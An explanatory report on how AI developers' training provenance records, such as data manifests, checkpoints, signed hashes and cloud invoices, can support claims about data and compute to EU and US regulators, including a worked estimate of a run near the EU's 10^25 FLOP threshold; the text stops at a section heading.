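# Training provenance records as evidence for claims to regulators and treaty partners

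## What are training provenance records, and what can they show?

A training provenance record describes how a developer made an AI model, including the data, the amount of computation, the code and settings, and the files produced. Developers keep these records to restart jobs after a crash, work out why one experiment beat another, and track spending. Regulators, courts and, in some proposals, treaty partners now have a use for them too, because they want to know things about a model that they can't learn by examining it. But the developer writes most of the records itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that customers and regulators accept claims about training data on the basis of trust and reputation, and that a developer could falsify a report on its own data.

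In the technical literature, the verifier is whoever checks such a claim, whether a regulator, an auditor, a court's expert or a treaty inspector. The literature also distinguishes data provenance from model provenance, which *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines as the history of the model's architecture, versions, parameters, code and libraries, including every change along the way. A claim to a regulator usually draws on both kinds of provenance.

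### What happens in a training run, and what it leaves behind

A large language model is a file of many billions of numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights or from those of an earlier model. For each batch of text, a program compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips to compute thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Some laws attach duties to models whose training compute passes a threshold.

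Chips fail during a run of that length, so the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. Choi and colleagues note that developers of large models save checkpoints routinely. This helps a verifier, because a series of checkpoints records the weights at successive points in the training.

A training run also generates many other records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer could record and later vouch for, including dataset versions, code, chip types, and start and end times. There are also bills and sales records, which other companies create.

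| Record | What it contains | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | Names, versions and fingerprints of the datasets, and how the run sampled from them | Developer |
| Code version | An identifier for the exact state of the training program and the software around it | Developer |
| Configuration file | Size and layout of the model, batch size, how far each update moves the weights, the seed numbers that fix "random" choices | Developer |
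| Job log | Start and end times, crashes, restarts, the error as training went on | Developer's software |
| Chip-hours | Number of chips multiplied by the hours the job held them | Developer, or a cloud provider that rents out the chips |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights at successive points | Developer |
| Cloud invoice | Account, type of chip, hours, price | Cloud provider |
| Electricity bill | Energy that a site drew over a period | Electricity supplier |
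| Chip sales record | Number and type of chips, and the buyer | Chip vendor |

A developer that loses its own part of this file can hardly recreate it, whereas an ordinary software company can in principle rebuild a program from its source code and get the build log back. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that training is not fully deterministic and concludes that the record is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came to be. That conclusion is a little strong. Tiny variations in the hardware do mean that no two runs end in exactly the same weights, as Choi and colleagues also say, but a verifier can test a surviving record by retraining a short stretch between two checkpoints and checking whether the result is close.

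### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Three cryptographic tools let an outsider check a file. The simplest is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from the whole file, whether the file holds one word or a terabyte of text. The widely used SHA-256 method turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore give a verifier the hash of a dataset today and keep the dataset private. If the developer hands over the dataset three years later, the verifier can hash it and compare the two hashes.

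A developer can also cover thousands of files with a single hash by hashing each file and then hashing the list of those hashes. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, uses a version of this method. For each pass through the data, it records all the checkpoints in a ledger as one combined hash.

A digital signature shows who signed a file, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. The verifier's software then checks the signature against the file and the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the file is unchanged. This assumes that nobody has stolen the private key and that the verifier knows whose public key it is using. An attestation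 is a signed statement that a record is what its signer says it is.

The signer's own clock is poor evidence of when a record was signed, since anyone can change the time on their computer. A trusted timestamp comes from a third party. The developer sends the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the two together and sends them back without ever seeing the file. A public log that accepts new entries but no edits serves much the same purpose. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering the hashes of the datasets in such a log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the list afterwards. *Attestream* (2026), a design for companies that supply training data, has the supplier register the hash, name and time before delivering anything, and compares this to a deposit with a notary.

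Suppose a developer writes a one-line record that lists model M, run 14, datasets 1 to 12, 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the hash of the finished weights. It signs the record on 2 June and obtains a timestamp that afternoon. In November a regulator checks the signature and timestamp, and both are valid. The regulator now knows that someone with the developer's private key signed the record, that nobody has altered it since, and that it existed by the afternoon of 2 June. If the weights on the developer's servers give the same hash, the regulator also knows which model file the record refers to.

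If run 14 also used a thirteenth dataset, full of pirated novels, and the engineer left it out of the record, every check would still pass, because the checks examine only the characters in the file, not the chips or the data. The developer could also deposit two versions in June, one listing twelve datasets and one listing thirteen, and produce whichever suits it in November. The timestamp doesn't prevent this unless the regulator can see everything the developer deposited.

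American evidence law similarly distinguishes whether a copy is authentic from whether its contents are true. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a party use a hash and a written certificate to show that a copy of a phone's data matches the original, without bringing a technician to court to testify. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), in the journal *Judicature*, stresses that the other side can still object to the messages on the phone as hearsay.

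*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) gives the same warning about the formats that software companies already use for signed build records, such as SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore. It rates these records as strong evidence of what a file is and how it was made, but cautions against automatically treating them as proof of anything else, such as the system's safety. It also describes an inventory tool, kBs-aibom, that marks each item as declared, inferred or unresolved. This seems like good practice for any provenance record, because without such labels readers can't tell assertions from observations in the same signed file.

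Early signing is still useful because a developer that wants to lie must choose its lies before anyone knows which facts will matter in a lawsuit, then keep every later document consistent with them. Few developers currently accept even this constraint. Tan and colleagues report that claims about training are rarely cryptographically bound to the models they describe.

### Four claims, and the evidence for each

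Regulators, courts and treaty partners ask about many things, but most of their questions about training come down to four claims.

Training provenance records can show how much compute the training used, and a verifier can calculate this in two ways. The first is to calculate how much arithmetic the training needed from the size of the model and the amount of data, which are given in the configuration file and the manifest. The second is to calculate how much arithmetic the hardware performed from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the share of their top speed at which they ran, which requires logs, records of chip-hours and bills. The two figures can differ even when the operator is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they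 repeated some calculations to save memory.

Evidence of which data a training run used starts with a manifest with hashes and access to the data itself. The manifest alone shows only which data the developer had available. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore uses provenance records to establish which datasets were eligible, and a separate proof to establish which batches the run actually used.

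To show which run produced a model, the developer needs a hash of the final weights and a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier needs a way to test whether the training described in the transcript produces those weights, because an untested transcript is very easy to fake. Choi and colleagues give the example of a developer that declares that training began from the finished weights.

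No document about a particular run can show that no other run took place. Shavit proposes to show this indirectly, in part by proving which other runs the chips carried out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the method, called compute accounting. The developer submits every workload from its data centres for checking, shows that none contributed to a forbidden run, and shows that together they account for the data centres' full computing capacity. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips offers 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified workloads total 6.9 million, at most 300,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, and the verifier can ask whether a run of that size would matter. The method does not account for computing at a data centre that the developer never disclosed.

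### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything the developer declared is true, and complete if the developer declared everything it had to declare. In the invented case, all twelve entries were true, but the declaration was incomplete because the developer left out the thirteenth dataset.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not use their civil nuclear programmes to make weapons. In a report to its board, it described its duty to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). The correctness check is meant to catch a state that diverts material it has declared, and the completeness check is meant to catch a state that holds or makes material it never declared. Financial auditors make almost the same distinction. *AS 1105*, the audit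 evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, distinguishes the assertion that recorded transactions occurred from the assertion that the accounts include all the transactions they should.

Correctness and completeness need different tests. To test correctness, a verifier picks an entry in the record, such as the one for run 14, asks for the checkpoints and retrains part of the run. To test completeness, the verifier starts from the hardware instead, because rechecking existing entries will not reveal a missing one. It picks a rack of chips and a week in April, and asks which entry accounts for them. A cryptographic log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before will reveal a deletion, because the chain breaks, but it will not reveal a run that was never logged.

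According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, nuclear inspectors historically began by checking whether a state's initial report was correct. Checking whether the report is complete is harder, and the article says inspectors cannot do this effectively without a high level of co-operation from the state. The current *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) states that comprehensive safeguards apply to all the material an agreement covers, whether or not the state declared it. It also states that absolute assurance is not possible, and the agency aims for "credible assurances".

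Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to computing in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. To test correctness, their verifier checks that the declared uses of AI chips happened as described and follow the rules. To test completeness, it checks that known data centres have no undeclared large jobs and that nobody has large hidden data centres. They add that a developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these checks is weakest, so the whole arrangement is roughly as good as its weakest check.

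### Whose records they are

A verifier that starts from events in the world, rather than from the developer's records, needs a source of facts that the developer did not write. This is the main reason it matters who holds a record. Under the PCAOB's auditing standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company than from inside it, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else. When auditors use the company's own information, they have to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them.

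The standard also covers a case that will be common with AI, in which a developer forwards its cloud provider's invoices as electronic files. The provider wrote the invoices, but the developer could have altered them. The auditor must therefore either find out how the developer received and stored them and whether it changed anything, or test the controls that should prevent changes. A regulator that wants the full benefit of an independent record should ask the cloud provider for it directly.

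Outside records are good evidence for a narrow set of facts. The *Judicature* article on the evidence rules describes the criminal case *United States v. Browne*, in which prosecutors offered Facebook chats as Facebook's business records. The appeals court accepted this for the accounts, dates and times, but not for the content of the chats, because Facebook did not verify or rely on what its users wrote. Similarly, a cloud provider charges by the chip and the hour, so its invoice is solid evidence that an account rented 8,000 chips for sixty days, but very weak evidence of what the customer ran on them. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, neither of which appears on an invoice or an electricity meter.

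Outsiders' records are less detailed than the developer's, but they are independent, so they are naturally used to set limits on what the developer's records can show. For example, a job log that shows more chip-hours than the cloud provider billed must be partly wrong. How much can be checked this way depends on how many outsiders hold records. A start-up that rents all its computing leaves records with a cloud provider, which in turn leaves records with an electricity supplier and a chip vendor. Google designs its own training chips and runs them in its own data centres. For a company like that, the electricity supplier is one of the few outsiders left, and its meter covers a whole site.

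## What must developers report to regulators about training?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed reporting duties. They fall on a model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. In the United States, several states have passed their own laws, which require reporting mostly on safety and much less on training.

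A law can require a developer to state a fact, estimate a number, or prove a claim to a verifier who doesn't trust the developer. The AI Act requires many statements and a few estimates. It doesn't require developers to prove how they trained a model, although the wording of one article comes close.

### Which models the EU rules cover

A developer has to work out for itself whether its model counts as general-purpose. The Act's definition depends on how many different tasks the model can do competently, which is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test based on training compute. A model meets the test if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion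 weights on a large amount of data.

The test is only indicative. The guidelines give the example of a speech transcription model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. It passes the test because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

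Many companies train someone else's model further. The guidelines treat such a company as a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^24 FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold as its cutoff instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. One company's legal duties can therefore depend on how well another company kept its records and how much of them it shared.

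The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. The Act therefore gives the Commission information about products but not a list of every model a developer has trained.

### What providers must supply

| Duty | Who receives the information | What the provider supplies | Statement, estimate or proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53 and Annex XI) | AI Office, on request | Origin and selection of the data, training compute, training time, energy use | Statement, with an estimate allowed for energy and, in practice, for compute |
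| Training-content summary (Article 53) | The public | Types, sources and rough size of the training data | Statement |
| Notification of a model above 10^25 FLOP (Article 52) | Commission, within two weeks | A compute figure and the method behind it | Estimate |
| Argument that such a model poses no systemic risk (Article 52, optional) | Commission | Evidence about the model's capabilities | Substantiated argument, with the burden on the provider |
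| Answer to an information request (Article 91) | Commission | Existing documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance | Statement, with supporting documents |

The technical documentation is the closest thing in the Act to a provenance record. Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what it must contain. The provider must describe the type and provenance of its data, the number of data points, and how it obtained, selected and cleaned them. It must also report the computational resources, the training time and the "known or estimated" energy consumption. Annex XI doesn't mention hashes, checkpoints or logs, so a provider can comply with a document that nobody could test against the model.

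Article 53 of the Act leaves room for stricter requirements by allowing the Commission to set methods for measuring compute and energy, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". Under certain conditions, providers of free and open-source models don't have to draw up the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish a training-content summary.

The summary is a separate document for the public, and providers must use the Commission's July 2025 template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and it requires fairly little detail. Providers report the size of each type of data only as a range. The middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a ten-thousand-fold difference. The provider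 names its large public datasets, says whether it used licensed data, user data or the output of other models, and lists the web domains from which it collected the most content. It also describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

"Large" here means more than 3% of the developer's public data of that type. If the pirated novels in the invented run 14 came from a dataset that made up 2% of the developer's public text data, the developer could leave out the dataset's name and include it only in a general description of its smaller datasets. The list of domains has a similar limit, because most providers need only list the top 10%. If a crawler collected text from 5 million domains, the summary would name 500,000 of them. Finding a pirate site on the list is therefore useful to a novelist, but the site's absence is very weak evidence that the developer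 didn't use it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* claims only that the summary helps rightsholders "better assess" what types of content a provider used and how far it respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. Under Recital 108, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has published a summary but doesn't check the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The Office, which supervises providers, therefore isn't expected to compare the summary with the data.

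Providers that train a model further after release must also update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it used for the modification, so a reader who wants the model's whole history has to find both summaries.

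### Models above 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A model with such capabilities is classed as having systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP, or after the provider learns that it will. Providers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total during training and for the rest of the model's life.

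The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notification to include "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the threshold. Under the guidelines, this information is a compute figure with two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. The figure can be off by up to 30%, and the guidelines don't require the provider to attach job logs or cloud invoices.

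This is a lenient reading of "demonstrate", but it makes some sense for the notification itself. Notifying brings a provider extra duties, so it has little reason to notify falsely. A developer has more incentive to claim falsely that it is below the threshold, where it doesn't have to notify anyone. The Commission receives no notification from a developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP or from one that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and kept quiet, so it can't use notifications to tell them apart. If it discovers the unreported model, it can designate it as one with systemic risk and fine the provider. It can also ask any provider for its technical documentation, which has to include the compute, but the developer calculates that figure too.

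Providers must meet a higher standard when they argue that a model above the threshold, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider and strongly advises including the model's architecture, the number of weights and training examples, and the methods of training and data selection. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers them. If the Commission accepts the arguments and later learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading, it can reverse its decision. Most of the evidence is still likely to be the provider's own benchmark results and records.

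Providers submit their notifications through EU SEND, an official platform that protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. The figures in a submission may still be wrong, as in any signed record.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking one of the duties above, ignoring a request for information, and answering one with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A developer can therefore be fined for leaving a dataset out of its answer as well as for lying about the datasets it lists. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, since negligence is enough.

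The regulator still has to discover the error, and its tools for this are limited. It can demand documents and access to the model for evaluation. An evaluation can show how a model behaves, but not how many chips the training used, and it reveals a dataset only if the model happens to reproduce some of the data. An article on the legal news site Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview staff, but only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model. For the models themselves, the article describes requests for information and evaluations.

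Tips from insiders may matter more, because an engineer who knows about an undeclared dataset is a source that the developer doesn't control. The AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The Commission's Joint Research Centre has also published a *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

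### Compliance and enforcement so far

The public summary is the only duty whose results outsiders can check for themselves, and developers published few summaries in the first year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study, supported by Mozilla, that graded five of them using a new framework based on existing standards and best practices for software quality management. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Among those that passed, Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM model clearly met the Act's standard, and the Swiss AI summary for Apertus got top marks throughout.

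OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template. Some companies had published a paragraph or two on training data with their other documentation. The transition period until August 2027 covers older models, but not those first released after August 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission was supposed to supervise compliance but had no power to enforce it. They also point out that small open-source teams wrote good summaries, so it is hard to believe that the task is too burdensome for the largest companies.

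Five developers is a very small sample, and all five chose to publish. The grades measure whether a summary is detailed and well put together, so a developer could get top marks for a summary that left out a dataset, as long as it described the others carefully.

The Commission took its first formal step in the last week of August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to Monday 24 August. That fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which on Wednesday 26 August reported an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The article on Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv had already reported the interview. That date probably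 comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted.

Some of the requests asked developers of advanced models about safety and security, including how they protect a model from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The others concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv reported that the copyright and data requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. But according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave that number for both kinds of request together, so the number of companies that had not published the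 form may be somewhat lower.

Regnier called them "simple requests for information", and it isn't entirely clear what happens to a company that ignores one. According to Mondaq's article, a company can be fined for not responding. According to Euractiv, the Commission first sends a second request and can fine the company if that goes unanswered too. The requests ask companies to describe what they do and to supply the missing summaries, so the Commission is collecting statements, in the sense used above.

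At first the Commission refused to name the recipients. In an October interview, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). She did not give a full list or say which companies had received the questions about summaries, so the Commission's announcements don't show which large developers have published a summary since the study. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which stressed that a request does not establish a breach.

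Fines may not come soon. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls informal technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

### What American law requires

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that was broader than Europe's in that it covered computing clusters as well as training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the government when they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. Compute accounting would need to start from a list of such clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

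California has since divided the subject between two laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. SB 53 covers developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. As in Europe, developers work out for themselves whether they have crossed the compute threshold, but they don't have to disclose the figure or how they calculated it. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

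AB 2013, California's counterpart to the EU's training-content summary, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, whatever the size of the model. Developers must list the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points, which can be a general range. They must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed any of the data, and when they collected the data. The law has no official template, names no agency to check the summaries and sets no penalty of its own. xAI has challenged it in court, partly on trade-secret grounds.

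New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements to SB 53. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A permanent office could build up the expertise to question what developers send it. That is less likely in California, where reports go to an emergency agency and the Attorney General handles enforcement. But RAISE, like SB 53, concentrates on safety policies and incidents, so the New York office won't routinely receive much information about training.

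| Law | What it requires about training | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute, data provenance, training time and energy on request; a public data summary; notification above 10^25 FLOP | AI Office, mainly through documents and dialogue |
| California SB 53 | No compute figure; the 10^26 FLOP threshold decides who is covered | Attorney General, after a suspected violation |
| California AB 2013 | A public summary of the datasets | No designated agency |
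| New York RAISE Act | Little beyond the threshold that decides who is covered | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The newest state measures introduce outside checks on AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. In California, AB 1405 covers the enrolment of AI auditors with the state, and SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify AI systems. Financial auditing suggests that rules for auditors are worth having, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has an interest in choosing a lenient one. How much an audit can verify about training will depend heavily on what the auditor examines. An auditor who compares job logs with the cloud provider's invoices could catch a false compute figure, but one who only confirms that staff followed the developer's safety policy will learn nothing about compute.

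## Can records support a claim about training compute?

A developer's records can usually show how much compute a training run used to within a factor of about two. That is precise enough to tell a small model from a very large one. But a developer whose total is close to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, can often arrive at a figure on either side of it without inventing anything. Developers estimate the total from either the hardware or the model and its data, rather than counting each operation, and the annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines gives a formula for each method.

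### Two formulas

The hardware-based formula starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

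The architecture-based formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

D counts a token again each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's worked examples trained on 61 billion tokens of text 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset as D would give a total 164 times too low.

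| Symbol | Quantity | Record that contains it | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | Job log; cloud invoice if the developer rents | Developer; cloud provider |
| L | Running time | Job log; cloud invoice if the developer rents | Developer; cloud provider |
| H | Peak speed of one chip | Chip maker's data sheet, read with the number format in the configuration file | Chip maker; developer |
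| U | Average share of peak speed reached | Performance logs | Developer |
| P | Number of weights | Configuration file, or the model file itself | Developer |
| D | Tokens processed, including repeats | Data manifest and job log | Developer |

A cloud invoice gives a regulator independent evidence of how many chips the developer used and for how long, and anyone who holds the model file can count its parameters. But only the developer records chip utilization and the number of training tokens, and each formula for training compute includes one of them.

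Utilisation varies a lot between runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, because chips often wait for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. The study is part of the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* and gives its authors' views, not the Commission's. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%.

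A chip's peak speed is typically about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers, and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The same invoice can therefore correspond to about twice as much compute if the developer trained in 8-bit, and the invoice won't show which format the developer used.

The architecture-based formula is a shortcut for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only the active weights. A regulator that counted every weight in the file would overestimate the compute. The shortcut also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25,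 a difference of about 6%.

### What counts towards the total

Before using either formula, the developer has to decide which compute to count. For the 10^25 threshold, the guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, they count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights.

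| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can't access, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one |
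| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |
| | Evaluations and safety testing |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The last exclusion applies to the earlier example, in which an operator's chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP because they repeated some calculations. Under the EU's rules, the operator can correctly declare 10^25 FLOP.

Synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produced, is the hardest item to document. Generating it takes about two operations per weight for each token. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The data manifest lists only those 10, so the evidence of the other 90 is in the log of the generation job, if the developer saved one.

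A developer that used another company's model to generate the data may not know how many weights that model has, and without that number it can't do the calculation. Erben and colleagues point to UltraFeedback, a dataset that its creators built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

The rule also oddly lets a developer lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text, which is a fair practical reason. Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude all synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

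The study also disagrees with the Commission about combined models. In its example, a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The guidelines would count the training of all ten, or 10^26 FLOP. The study would count only the training of the largest, because combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. It concedes that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models.

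### A run close to the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. The Commission's examples use a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip, and the developer's logs show 40% utilisation. The hardware-based formula gives:

8,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The model has 250 billion weights and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so the architecture-based formula gives:

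6 × 250 × 10^9 × 5.5 × 10^12 = 8.25 × 10^24 FLOP

The two estimates agree to within 1% and both are below 10^25, so the developer doesn't notify the Commission.

If utilisation was 50%, the hardware-based estimate rises to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. An official who had only the cloud invoice and assumed 50%, as the Commission's examples do, would get this figure. The estimate crosses the threshold at about 49% utilisation.

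Synthetic data can have the same effect with utilisation still at 40%. Suppose 400 billion of the training tokens were private synthetic text, which the developer selected from 4 trillion tokens that another model with 250 billion weights generated on other chips. Generating them took:

2 × 250 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

This brings the total to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither the invoice for the 8,000 chips nor the 6 · P · D calculation covers the compute used to generate the tokens. A developer that counted only the tokens it kept would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP and stay below the threshold.

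The guidelines let providers use any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported 8.2 × 10^24, that allows a true total between 5.7 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25. Both corrected totals fall inside this range. Any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could be within the permitted error while the true total is above the threshold.

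The Commission explains that it allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example before training is complete. A developer that already has a better figure doesn't have this difficulty. The margin is therefore very unlikely to be meant to let a developer that believes the total is 1.03 × 10^25 report 8.2 × 10^24, though a literal reading might allow it. The rules on what to include also still apply, so leaving out known synthetic data is a mistake even if the result is only 20% too low.

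A regulator needs to see how the developer calculated its figure to tell an honest error from a self-serving one. Under the guidelines, providers should document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. For the hypothetical run, the most useful documents would be the performance logs behind the 40% figure and the log of the synthetic data job.

A higher threshold would only move the uncertain range. At 10^26 FLOP, the threshold Erben and colleagues recommend, developers with estimates between 7.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 would face the same uncertainty. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

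### Comparing the two estimates

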